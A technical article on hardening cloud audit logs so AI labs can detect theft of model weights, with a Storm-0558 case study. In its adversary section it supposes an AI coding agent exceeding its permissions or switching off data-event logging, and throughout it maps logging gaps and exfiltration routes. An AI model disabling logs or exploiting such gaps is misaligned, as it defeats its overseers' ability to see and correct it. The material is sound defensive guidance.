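# Tamper-resistant centralized cloud audit logging for AI training environments

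## What cloud audit logs record and who might want to alter them

A cloud audit log records who did what to a customer's cloud resources, when, and from where. The three largest public clouds, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, all keep such logs. They can do so because customers create machines, open storage and change permissions by sending requests to the provider's programming interface (API), and the provider can log each request as it handles it.

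Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so an AI lab that trains its models on a public cloud may have only its audit logs to reveal the theft. A thief who knows this has a motive to stop, edit or delete them. Tamper-resistant logging is meant to preserve the record even if an intruder or insider has administrator rights. Centralized logging gathers the whole lab's records in one place that very few people can access. Choosing which logs to keep matters as much as protecting them. In the 2023 Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, a log that cost extra exposed the attackers, but how they stole the signing key they used remained unexplained because other logs were missing.

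### An example lab

A lab that trains on AWS might split its work among four accounts. Each account has its own resources and permissions, like a project on Google Cloud or a subscription on Azure. The training account runs the cluster of machines that trains the model. The weight storage account holds the finished weights and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the training job saves as it runs, often with the optimizer's state. Researchers run evaluations and small experiments in the research account. The log archive account only receives and stores logs.

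The lab's largest model has one trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). They fit on a portable drive, and a connection running at a full 100 gigabits per second can transfer them in 160 seconds.

### How a request becomes a record

Suppose a training job has crashed and must reload its last checkpoint. The job runs in the training account and the checkpoint is in the weight storage account, so the job first takes on a role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. It then acts under a session identity, the name that appears in the logs for that use of the role. The request to take on the role (`AssumeRole`) is also logged. According to AWS's *Why didn't my CloudTrail logs capture IAM user activity?*, these records appear under the token service, `sts.amazonaws.com`, and sign-ins to the web console appear under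 `signin.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator who searches under the identity service, IAM, will find neither.

Next, the job sends a `GetObject` request for one checkpoint file to S3, AWS's object storage. S3 checks whether the credentials are valid, and then whether the role may read that file. CloudTrail, the AWS service that writes the audit log, delivers no event for an S3 request with invalid credentials. It generally does log a request from a caller who has valid credentials but lacks permission, and AWS's storage blog notes that the event for a failed request includes an error code such as `AccessDenied`.

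If the lab has switched on logging for object reads, CloudTrail now writes an event, a block of structured text. Of the thirty or so fields in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an investigator leans on these:

- `userIdentity` holds who made the request, including the role and the session.
- `eventSource`, `eventName` and `requestParameters` hold the service, the action and the details that came with it. For the checkpoint these would be `s3.amazonaws.com`, `GetObject`, and the names of the storage bucket and the file.
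- `eventTime` is the moment the request finished, in coordinated universal time.
- `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` hold the network address and the program that made the call.
- `errorCode` holds the reason for a failure, and is absent if the request succeeded.

Some of these fields are harder to fake than others. The time comes from the clock of the AWS host that answered the request, so an intruder can't alter it by resetting the clock on a training machine. The calling program supplies the user agent, so a thief can set it to anything. The response field is empty for reads, and the log may include a count of the bytes transferred for `GetObject`, but AWS does not guarantee it.

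AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes a full example of a logged event. It shows that the user Mary_Major called `StartLogging` on a trail, the CloudTrail setting that controls which events go to which storage bucket. She made the call with the AWS command-line tool from the address 192.0.2.0 at 21:33:41 on 19 July 2023, 22 minutes after starting a session without multi-factor authentication. Turning logging off also creates an event, which matters when someone wants to get rid of the log.

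The last step is delivery. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* says log files arrive an average of about five minutes after the call, but doesn't guarantee this. Copying the example lab's full model takes 160 seconds, so the copy could be finished before the first record of it arrives. If CloudTrail cannot reach the bucket, it keeps trying for 30 days. Events in the files are in no particular order, and AWS warns in its list of common questions that the same event may arrive twice, with the same `eventID` both times. An investigator therefore has to sort and deduplicate the events before drawing conclusions from their sequence.

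Keeping training and weight storage in separate accounts helps here because AWS delivers management and data events both to the account that made the call and to the account that owns the resource, provided each has a trail that collects them. An intruder who has taken over the training account and sabotaged its trail would still have to remove or alter the copy in the weight storage account. The two copies can differ, however. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* lists cross-account cases in which the caller's copy of a denied request is partly redacted or never arrives.

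### Management events and data events

A management event records a change to, or query of, the configuration of cloud resources, such as creating a storage bucket, attaching permissions to a role, or setting up a trail. A data event records an action on the data, such as reading a stored object. The checkpoint read above is a data event, and so is the theft of the weights if the thief reads them from storage the same way.

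AWS trails leave out data events unless the customer adds them, and AWS charges for them. The lab also has to decide in advance whether to log them, because logging covers only what happens after it is turned on. Customers learn this when they ask AWS who deleted their files.

Google Cloud and AWS categorize reads of configuration differently. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Admin Activity logs cover configuration changes, while Data Access logs cover reads of configuration and actions on data. An intruder who lists the trails and permissions in an AWS account produces management events. On Google Cloud, the equivalent reads fall under the Data Access logs, which are off by default for every service except the BigQuery database. Azure's default log does not typically capture reads either, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*.

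Encrypting the weights can give a lab a second trace of access to them. If the lab uses a key in AWS's key management service, which holds keys and records their use, anyone reading the weights needs the key as well as the file, and AWS classes `Decrypt` as a management event. But AWS's *ACCT.07 Deliver CloudTrail logs to a protected S3 bucket* sets a minimum for production that keeps write events, such as disabling a key, and drops high-volume reads, including `Decrypt`. That is a reasonable way for most companies to save money, but a lab worried about its weights should record `Decrypt` events too.

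### What the providers keep by default

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each keep some records that the customer cannot remove. *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes AWS's event history as an immutable record of the past 90 days of management events. Google Cloud keeps entries for 400 days in a storage container named `_Required`, and the customer can change neither the period nor the contents. Azure keeps such records in its activity log. Azure customers rely on Microsoft Entra ID, the identity service, for records of sign-ins, and Microsoft keeps its activity logs for 7 to 30 days depending on the licence. Microsoft's list of logs for its object storage puts reads of stored files in a separate category, `StorageRead`.

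| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists by default | Event history of management events | Admin Activity, System Event and Policy Denied logs; Data Access logs for BigQuery only | Activity log of management operations, mostly without reads; Entra ID activity logs |
| How long it lasts | 90 days | 400 days in `_Required` (Admin Activity, System Event); 30 days in `_Default` (the rest), unless the customer sets another period | 90 days for the activity log; 7 to 30 days for Entra ID |
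| Customer must switch on | Data events; network activity events (calls through private network endpoints); a trail for anything older than 90 days | Data Access logs for all other services | Resource logs, including `StorageRead`, `StorageWrite` and `StorageDelete`; an export for anything older than 90 days |
| Beyond the customer's control | Event history | Admin Activity and System Event logs in `_Required` | Activity log entries, which customers cannot change or delete |
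| Documentation | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |

The records beyond the customer's control can show that somebody changed a permission or stopped a trail. They do not include reads of stored weights, so they cannot show that somebody copied a model.

A lab with several accounts will also find the AWS history awkward to search, because each search covers only one account and one Region (a geographical group of data centres) and allows only one filter besides the time range. In its FAQ, AWS limits the history to events that create, modify or delete something and directs customers who want read-only activity to a trail, but its user guide doesn't exclude read-only events. A lab can check by listing its trails, which is a read-only call, and then looking for that call in the history. For a longer or broader record, it needs a trail. CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store that used to be the alternative,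 closed to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to AWS.

### Four adversaries

An outsider with stolen credentials has whatever rights those credentials carry. A researcher's credentials probably give no power over logging, in which case the intruder's best cover is that every record contains the researcher's name. An intruder with an administrator's credentials can stop or delete a trail that belongs to the account, which ends delivery to the storage bucket. The event history continues, so the call that stopped the trail stays visible for 90 days. A trail set up for the lab's whole organization is safer because ordinary member accounts can see it but cannot modify or delete it. An intruder with rights over the bucket could more quietly break its access policy so that CloudTrail cannot deliver logs, and hope that nobody repairs it within the 30 days of retries. The intruder can also just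 wait, because if the lab relies on defaults and takes four months to notice a break-in, the early management events will have expired without any tampering.

An insider administrator doesn't need to break in and already knows which logs the lab collects. With rights over the log archive account, this person could delete the files outright if nothing else locks the storage. More subtly, they could disable data events on Monday, copy the weights on Tuesday, and re-enable data events on Wednesday. Nobody could recover a record of Tuesday's reads afterwards, and the two management events recording the changes would look like an attempt to save money. On Google Cloud, the same person could disable Data Access logs or shorten the time that the `_Default` bucket keeps them.

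Google Cloud also does not generate audit logs for resources that are open to all users or to all signed-in users. If an administrator opened the weights to the public for an hour, the Admin Activity log, which nobody can turn off, would record the permission changes, but no audit log would record who downloaded what while they were public.

An AI agent acting beyond its permission is in some ways the most unusual of the four. Suppose the lab runs a coding agent in the research account. Like any other job, the agent works through a role, and that role's permissions determine what it can do to the logs. If an engineer lets it use the engineer's own session identity, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them made a given call. Even an agent that isn't trying to hide anything might well switch off data event logging if told to cut the cloud bill, and the lab would lose the same records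 as it would to a saboteur.

Default logs also record little of what agents do. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. Google Cloud's own MCP servers write Data Access logs, which the customer has to enable. AWS classes agents' use of some MCP tools as data events, along with activity in the code interpreter and browser it hosts for agents, and data events are also off by default. A lab that keeps the default settings would see an agent create a machine but might see very little of what the agent did through its tools.

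Every guarantee in the table restricts customers, so it may not stop an intruder inside the cloud provider. Someone who controlled the provider's own systems might read the disks underneath S3 without making a `GetObject` request, which would leave CloudTrail with nothing to record. They might also suppress events or rewrite them before delivery. It is hard to judge from outside how feasible this is at any of the three companies, and their customer documentation does not settle it. Google Cloud offers Access Transparency, a log of what its staff do when they access a customer's content. It should help against a support engineer who uses the normal tools to look where they shouldn't, but much less against someone who controls the logging system, since Google writes that log too. The lab can keep copies of its logs with another company, which protects records that have already arrived there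 but cannot capture events the provider never recorded.

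## How an extra-cost log exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used forged credentials to read the email of senior US officials on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and US investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which a panel of US officials and private security specialists wrote after interviewing 20 organizations, including Microsoft. The Board found that the group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

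### The stolen key and the forged tokens

When someone signs in to a cloud email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The email service lets the user in if the signature is valid. Anyone who has the key can write a token in another user's name without the password. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for its consumer accounts.

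Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. But it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a large outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

Even so, a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft had started listing its consumer and enterprise keys at one shared address, but it hadn't adequately updated its token-checking software to tell them apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for government mailboxes. The Board concluded that the key and this flaw together let the group access essentially any Exchange Online account.

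The victims had few clues because the intruder needed neither their passwords nor malware on their laptops, and the tokens passed Microsoft's checks. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen credentials in the usual way. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, but this did not help.

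### How the State Department noticed

Exchange Online can write a record called `MailItemsAccessed` when a program opens mail. Like an AWS data event, it shows that somebody read content, and in 2023 it also cost extra. Microsoft offered it only with Purview Audit (Premium), a logging product included in the State Department's G5 licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later described these records in its *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025). Each one can include the user, the network address, the program that opened the mail, and an identifier for the application acting on the user's behalf. A session identifier links everything done in one sign-in, even if the intruder changes network address.

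The amount of detail in the log depends on how the program fetched the messages. If it opened them one at a time, which Microsoft calls a bind, the log identifies each message but combines accesses within two minutes into a single record. If it copied a whole folder, which Microsoft calls a sync, the log records only the folder, and an investigator has to assume that the intruder took everything in it.

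Exchange Online may also stop logging access to a mailbox for 24 hours if the mailbox generates more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours. An intruder who reads a lot of mail could therefore go unrecorded for a day. Microsoft told CISA that fewer than one percent of mailboxes ever reach this limit, so reaching it is itself suspicious.

The State Department's security team had three years of experience with odd access to its mailboxes, and it used the log to write its own alert rules. It first listed every application that opened mailboxes on its systems, then worked out how those applications normally interacted with Exchange Online. The rules raised an alert when activity departed from that baseline. The team called one of them "Big Yellow Taxi".

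Checking applications was a good way to catch this intruder because a forged token can name any user. A check of user names would have shown the expected person opening each mailbox. If an official normally reads mail in Outlook on a laptop and on a phone, and a third application starts fetching the same mail, the log will include that application's identifier, whatever name is on the token. CISA later advised other agencies to look for `MailItemsAccessed` events with irregular application identifiers, and Microsoft used the same clue to find victims.

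On 15 June 2023 the State Department's team saw anomalies in access to its mail systems, and the next day, a Friday, the Big Yellow Taxi rule raised several alerts. Although the rule had produced false positives before and the activity could have been normal, the team rated the alerts as a moderate-level event, contacted Microsoft the same day and kept working through the holiday weekend. By 19 June it had established that somebody had accessed six accounts, including those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

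The State Department detected the intrusion quickly but did not find every compromised account at first. It told the FBI that the access to its mailboxes had begun on 13 June, three days before the alerts. It later found seven more compromised accounts, one of them only by analysing a server that the group had rented and the authorities had seized.

The Board wrote that buying the extra logging "alone would not have been enough", because few organizations analysed the voluminous `MailItemsAccessed` log in detail and smaller ones would struggle to do so. Besides the log, the State Department had a team that had spent years learning what normal access looked like and an analyst who took a doubtful alert seriously. It is hard to say which of the three another victim would have needed most, but without the log, the team and the analyst would have had no record of mailbox access to examine.

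CISA also tested whether a more careful intruder could have avoided appearing in the log. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated similar tokens through the web version of Outlook and used them to imitate the requests that the group had made to extract email. Microsoft noticed the test while it was under way. A later examination of the group's tools confirmed that the imitation was accurate apart from the forgery. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided generating `MailItemsAccessed` records during the intrusion.

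This is strong evidence about one method of taking mail from one service. It doesn't rule out other routes, and a lab would have to repeat the exercise for each way of reading its weights. But it shows why a log written by the service that hands over the data is so useful. Storm-0558 controlled its own servers and could forge its identity, but it still had to request the mail from Exchange Online.

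### What the missing logs hid

On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. Microsoft first reported that the group had accessed and taken the department's data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June, 15 days earlier. An investigation that started from the first date would have missed the earlier access.

The Commerce Department could not properly check either date itself. Microsoft switched on enhanced logging for the department, but the records began only on the day of activation because Microsoft had not collected them earlier for a customer without the licence. Microsoft had learned some of what it knew about the intrusion from other logs, which it kept for internal use. The department asked for those logs and received parts of its general audit log and a list of network addresses to search for. The Board found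 that this incomplete set limited the department's assessment of the damage. The British victims also lacked enhanced logging, so the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims of earlier activity.

The State Department noticed the group on its own after three days, while the Commerce Department heard about it from Microsoft 17 days after the earliest known access. Some of that 14-day difference must come from the State Department's experienced team rather than the log. The log's importance is clearer from the Commerce Department's inability to look back, because even a skilled team could not have recovered records that were never made.

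Limited log retention may also have hidden the start of the whole intrusion. Microsoft gave 15 May as the beginning, but the Board heard that the true date might be earlier, because Microsoft had relied on logs kept for a standard 30 days. The State Department's report reached Microsoft on 16 June, 32 days after 15 May, so the published start date is about as far back as those logs would go. However, Microsoft found that the first malicious activity came after the group set up servers for the operation, which would fit a start in May if those were its first servers, and the Board settled on May.

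The largest gap concerns how the group obtained the key, for which Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. One was that a quantum computer had broken the encryption, and another was that an insider had stolen the key as it was being created. For each hypothesis, teams tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. A commentator on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a security site, had never seen so many parallel teams in an incident response and worried that they might work in isolation from one another. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating.

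Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that Storm-0558 obtained the key after getting into its corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account. The engineer came from a company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, that the engineer's account could reach. It then realized that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public statement until 12 March 2024.

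The Board says Microsoft knows neither how nor when the group got the key, whereas CISA's playbook dates the theft to late 2021. The Board's position seems safer, since CISA offers no evidence for its date and Microsoft had no logs of the theft. Without logs, Microsoft cannot be sure that it has blocked the route the thief used or that the thief took nothing else. The Board lists the possible theft of other keys as unresolved.

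If the group had the key from 2021, it might have been reading mail for two years before anyone noticed. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), noted that Microsoft had advised customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. He said customers with the cheaper E3 licence had logs going back only to June 2023, while those with the E5 licence had them back to September 2022. Only customers who had set up premium logging before April 2021, or had been exporting their logs since then, would have the full period.

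### A stolen key compared with stolen weights

The group first copied a key and then used it to copy email. A theft of model weights would be like the theft of the key in that the thief would need to take them only once, and like the theft of the email in that nobody could undo the copying afterwards.

Stolen model weights can be used without contacting the victim's systems, whereas a stolen signing key is useful only against systems that trust it. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Exchange Online each time it wanted to read mail, and each time somebody could have noticed. The State Department detected the use of the key without knowing about its theft. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on machines unknown to the lab, and the lab's logs won't record it. The lab might eventually recognize its model in somebody else's product, but that would probably come late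 and wouldn't show how the weights got out.

Microsoft could also cancel the key, and did so on 24 June. Almost at once, it saw the group fall back on phishing to try to regain access to the same mailboxes. Microsoft no longer used the key, so any new token signed with it had to be a forgery, and the group's further attempts helped to show how far its access had extended. (According to the Board's chronology, Microsoft revoked the key two days before it worked out that the key was behind the tokens. The chronology doesn't explain the order.) A lab can't cancel a stolen copy, which will go on working even if the lab changes the passwords and encryption keys that protect its own.

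For these reasons, a record of the original access and fast detection both matter more for weights than for a signing key. Three days was quick enough for the State Department to limit an ongoing intrusion. But the example lab's two terabytes can be stolen in 160 seconds, and an alert three days later could only help identify the thief and how they got in.

The lab has one advantage over Microsoft, which is that its data is much larger than a signing key. A key is small enough to go unnoticed in a crash dump, and copying it adds almost nothing to network traffic. Two terabytes of data take up a lot of storage and have to leave over a connection or on a device. A lab that has lost the record of the data being read may therefore still find the transfer, whereas Microsoft could search for years without knowing what a transfer of the key would look like.

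The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to the systems that hold such keys, analyse those logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is in use plus at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. Model weights have no expiry date, so a lab following this advice would have to set one by judging when a model would no longer be worth stealing.

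### What Microsoft changed and what still costs extra

Microsoft began to change its pricing well before the Board reported. It disclosed the intrusion on 11 July 2023. Eight days later, after discussions with CISA and others, it announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that more customers would get security logs. Microsoft moved 31 categories of log from the premium tier to the standard one, according to Cimpanu (2023) in *Microsoft feels the heat, gives customers access to more cloud security logs*. These included `MailItemsAccessed`. The rollout ran from September 2023 to June 2024, and Microsoft also raised the default retention for standard customers from 90 to 180 days.

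In its March 2024 report, the Board went further and addressed the whole industry. It wrote that the practice of selling detailed security logs as a paid extra "should stop." It asked cloud providers to agree on a minimum logging standard in a task force led by CISA. Under that standard, all access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider's own staff, would produce logs. The customer would get these logs at no additional charge, and the provider would keep them for at least six months by default. The Board also wanted FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, to strengthen its logging requirements along the same lines.

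Microsoft's 180-day retention period roughly matches the six months that the Board asked for, but it applies to customers' audit records, and the investigation of the stolen key failed for lack of Microsoft's internal logs. Microsoft launched a broader security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Joyce (2024), who was a member of the Board, credited the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to improve its foundations. Still, keeping customers' records for 180 days would not have helped with a theft that may have happened two years before anyone looked for it.

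CISA gave federal agencies its playbook for the new logs in February 2024 and released it to the public in January 2025. Much of it explains how to do what the State Department had done. One sample query counts how often each application opens mail each day, so an analyst can spot a new application or a sudden spike. CISA suggests no thresholds for alerts because normal activity differs between organizations.

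The playbook also shows that a log without a licence fee can still be expensive and take work to set up. CISA warns that log volume may grow as much as tenfold, and told agencies that neither it nor the White House budget office would pay for the storage. The two events that record users' searches in email and in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, are off by default. If a customer turns on the email event, Microsoft stops managing which events are logged for that type of sign-in, so the customer may no longer get new ones automatically. Intruders are known to disable such logging, so an administrator can check for sabotage by listing each mailbox's settings.

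By 2026 the main benefit of the premium tier is longer log retention. Microsoft lists 180 days for standard customers, up to a year for premium customers, and ten years with a further add-on. The one-year default covers email, files and the identity service, according to EPC Group's *Microsoft Purview Audit Premium Enterprise Forensic Investigation Guide*, and other services stay at 180 days. Premium customers can also retrieve their logs about twice as fast, which helps organizations that export them continuously. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, puts the list price of one package that includes the premium tier at $12 per user per month on top of an E3 licence. For a lab with 500 staff, that would be $72,000 a year.

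Microsoft keeps an audit record for a year instead of 180 days only if the user whose activity generated it has a premium licence. Redress Compliance recommends buying that licence only for the users who need it. This saves money, but a lab that bought it only for its security team and executives would lose a junior researcher's records after 180 days. Intruders use whichever account is easiest to steal, so the records of an intrusion could be among those lost.

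All of these changes concern Microsoft's office software, and Azure and AWS still don't log reads of stored files by default. The Board's proposed standard would cover these reads, because it applies to any business data that customers keep in the cloud. A lab that stores its weights on either platform and accepts the defaults has no log that would show an intruder reading them, just as the Commerce Department had no such log for its email before June 2023.

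## Logging every read of the weights in cloud storage

When a program reads an encrypted checkpoint from S3, AWS can record the program assuming a role, S3 using the encryption key, and the request for the file. The record of the file request matters most because it shows what the program read, but it helps find a culprit only if the name on it belongs to a single person, job or agent. The lab can use the record of key use to check whether any file requests are missing from the log.

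### Naming people, jobs and agents

AWS logs a `ConsoleLogin` event when a researcher signs in to its web console, then the usual `AssumeRole` event when they take on a role that is allowed to read the weights. Every later request under that role includes the role's name and a session name, as in `assumed-role/weight-reader/mchen`. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, an S3 data event also shows who issued the session and whether the person used multi-factor authentication.

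The program that takes on the role usually sets the session name, which may not identify anyone. AWS's sample query for tracing one person's reads searches for that person's name in the session name, so it can't separate the lab's scripts if they all call their session `training`. A program that uses the role attached to an AWS virtual machine gets the machine's ID as its session name, so all such programs on that machine look alike in the log. The ID is of little use later unless the lab kept a record of what ran on each machine.

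A thief can also choose a misleading session name. To prevent this, the lab can use the role's trust policy, which sets who may take on the role, to require that the session name match the caller's user name. AWS also has a separate field called source identity, which the caller sets when first taking on a role. It carries over if the session takes on further roles, and nobody can change it during the session. The lab can refuse any attempt to take on the role without it.

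A person's sign-in name works well as a session name. For a training job, the lab could use the job number, such as `pretrain-0412`, and have the scheduler request the credentials so that the job can't set its own session name. A coding agent should have its own role, a new session name for each task, and the source identity of the engineer who started it. A read by the agent might appear as `agent-eval/task-7731` with the source identity `mchen`, while the engineer's reads would appear under `weight-reader`. This works only if the agent can't use the engineer's own credentials, and it may be able to if both work on the same laptop.

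Investigators also have to search for the right identity types. AWS warns that a query for assumed roles misses people and programs logged as `FederatedUser` or `WebIdentityUser`, which sign in through an outside identity provider.

Google Cloud and Azure logs also may not identify the person who read the weights. On Google Cloud, jobs act as service accounts, and if one account impersonates another, the log can show the chain. An Azure storage account comes with two access keys that each give access to everything in it, and the log records a read with one of those keys as a key read, without a person's name. A lab on Azure should therefore turn off key access and require everyone to sign in through Entra ID.

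### What the key records add

If the lab encrypts its checkpoints with a key in the key management service, it can get a second record of each read. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that without Bucket Keys, S3 calls the key service for every request, which produces an event identifying the object. If an insider switched off S3 data events for a day to copy the weights, that day's `Decrypt` events would still identify the checkpoint files, provided the lab's trail keeps those events.

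AWS charges for these calls and offers a cheaper option called a bucket key. S3 fetches a short-lived key for the whole bucket and uses it for many requests, which AWS says can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99 percent. Bucket keys also make the logged key requests much less useful as evidence, because there are far fewer of them and they identify only the bucket.

S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, so that every requester appears in the log. But it treats callers as different requesters only if they use different roles or accounts, or the same role with different limits on its permissions. If a training job has just read a checkpoint as `weight-reader`, a thief who uses the same role a minute later may generate no key event. S3 also doesn't check the key's access policy again for requests it serves with a bucket key, so withdrawing a role's right to use the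 key may not stop its reads immediately.

A lab that can afford it should leave bucket keys off for its weights. It also needs to check the individual files, because whoever uploads a file can override the bucket's setting for that file. Another option is S3's dual-layer encryption, which does not support bucket keys.

### The record of the read itself

AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* explains that each data event covers a single request. A program that fetches a large checkpoint in thousands of pieces therefore generates thousands of events, all with the same file name. An investigator has to add up these events to find out how much somebody took.

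AWS publishes a query that sums the `bytesTransferredOut` field for each user and bucket and converts the total to gigabytes. If the field is missing from an event, the query counts that event as zero bytes, so the total may be too low. Comparing the number of events with the number that a full download would need gives a rough check. The query can't measure uploads because the corresponding field for uploads comes back as zero.

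The lab also has to tell CloudTrail exactly what to log. AWS's *Logging data events* sets out the choices, and several of them could leave reads out:

- The customer can log reads, writes or both. A trail that logs only writes will record somebody deleting a checkpoint but not somebody downloading it.
- Each type of resource needs its own entry. Files in ordinary buckets come under `AWS::S3::Object`, while files in directory buckets, which S3 offers for faster access, come under `AWS::S3Express::Object`.
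- The customer can limit logging to certain buckets or to files whose names start in a certain way. If a job saves a checkpoint under a new prefix, the trail may miss it.

S3 also has an older kind of log, called server access logs. These cost nothing beyond storage if the lab has them delivered to a bucket. They include some details that data events lack, such as the object's size and how long the transfer took. But AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* describes their delivery as best-effort and warns that they are not a complete accounting of requests. Most records arrive within a few hours, but some may never arrive. S3 may also fail to log some requests in the first hour after the lab turns the logs on.

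Server access logs are also harder to protect than CloudTrail logs. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, only CloudTrail log files come with a signature or hash that reveals changes. Free delivery can send server access logs only to a bucket in the same account and Region as the bucket being read, and AWS notes that the destination can't use Object Lock, the S3 feature that prevents deletion. An intruder who controls the weight storage account could therefore reach both the weights and this log of their use. Paid delivery through CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log service, can send the records to another account.

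AWS's storage blog also describes CloudTrail delivery as best-effort, so the difference in reliability is smaller than it may look. The best approach is to rely on CloudTrail data events and keep access logs as a cross-check. A request that appears only in the access logs would suggest that somebody has interfered with the trail. AWS's usage reports provide another count, which can include requests that never reached the access logs.

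For now, requests with invalid credentials also appear only in access logs, not in CloudTrail. AWS says in the China edition of its user guide that CloudTrail will start delivering these failures on 21 December 2026 to trails that already log S3 data events. AWS will charge for them at the normal rate unless the customer excludes them.

Neither S3 log records a request that the policy on a private network endpoint refuses. For example, if the policy allows only the lab's own buckets, it blocks a thief on a training machine who tries to upload the weights to an outside bucket, but the lab would need network activity events from the endpoint to see the attempt.

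### Copying without an ordinary download

S3 can copy files from one bucket to another by itself, so a thief can copy the weights to an outside account without downloading them first.

| Route | Event when someone sets it up | Event when the data moves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy within S3 | None | `CopyObject`, or `UploadPartCopy` for large files |
| Replication | `PutBucketReplication` | `InitiateReplication` |
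| Access for another account | `PutBucketPolicy`, `PutBucketAcl` or `PutObjectAcl` | `GetObject` |
| Disk snapshot | `CreateSnapshot`, then `ModifySnapshotAttribute` to share it | `GetSnapshotBlock`, or `SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated` if another account makes a disk from it |
| Pre-signed link | None | `GetObject`, marked `QueryString` |

Most of AWS's sample queries cover only `GetObject`, `PutObject` and `DeleteObject`, so an investigator who used them unchanged would miss a thief who copied the weights within S3 by calling `CopyObject`. The lab should also test whether a trail limited to the weight bucket records a copy out of it, because the event might be tied to the bucket that receives the file.

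S3 replication automatically copies new files to a second bucket, so a thief might prefer it for a training run still in progress. One change to the settings would send every later checkpoint to the thief without another request from the thief's credentials. That change is a management event, so a trail records it even when data event logging is off. *AWS S3 Bucket Replicated to Another Account*, a detection rule from the security company Elastic listed on detection.fyi, raises an alert when the destination bucket belongs to a different account. Such replication is common in organizations with several accounts, according to the rule's notes, so the lab needs a list of approved destinations.

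If somebody gives another account access to the weights, AWS still delivers the read events to the bucket's owner, even if the owner has no right to read the file. The record of how the outsider got permission can be less complete. For example, if another account grants access to an email address, the bucket owner sees that the account changed the permissions, but not which address got access or what access it got. AWS CloudTrail also records reads by anonymous users, while Google Cloud's audit logs omit such reads of public files.

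Snapshots are copies of a machine's virtual disk, so they matter if the disk has ever held weights. A thief can read a snapshot through AWS's API in blocks of 512 KiB, and each read generates a `GetSnapshotBlock` event if the lab logs that type. Copying the example lab's full model this way would take about 3.8 million reads. The thief would leave fewer events by sharing the snapshot with an outside account, making a disk from it there, and reading the files on a machine that the lab can't see. The lab would then have only the events for creating, sharing and using the snapshot.

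A pre-signed link is a web address that contains a signature made with somebody's credentials. Anyone who has the link can fetch the file until the link expires. Creating a link generates no log event, because the signing happens on the signer's computer. Using it generates a normal `GetObject` event under the signer's identity, so if a researcher posts a link in a chat, the log will show the researcher reading the file from every IP address where someone opened the link.

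AWS's *Identifying presigned requests* says that the log marks reads made through pre-signed links with the authentication method `QueryString`, whereas most other reads have `AuthHeader`. The marker alone doesn't prove that anybody shared a link, because the S3 web console also makes a pre-signed link when a person clicks the download button, as AWS's *Appendix A* explains. A better sign of sharing is a `QueryString` read from a network address that the signer has never used.

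The logs leave out the link's signature, according to AWS's *Logging interactions and mitigations*, so somebody who can read the logs can't reuse a link that is still valid. If the lab needs to share files this way, it can give each link a custom parameter that identifies the recipient and appears in the server access logs. AWS suggests this for software companies that want to bill customers for downloads.

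### Access by the provider's own staff

A customer's ordinary audit log may not show a provider's employee looking at the customer's files, and the three providers deal with this differently.

Each entry in Google Cloud's Access Transparency log includes the resource, the time, the employee's location and the reason for the access, such as a support case. Google does not write an entry when the law forbids it to tell the customer or when an automated job accesses the data, for example to compress it.

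Azure's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject a Microsoft engineer's request before the engineer can access the customer's data to resolve a support case. A request expires after four days without an answer, and the activity log records both the request and the decision. Microsoft does not use Lockbox for emergencies outside its normal procedures, for legal demands, or when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while fixing the platform. For a lab, an approval step is better than a log, because a log entry may arrive after somebody has copied the weights.

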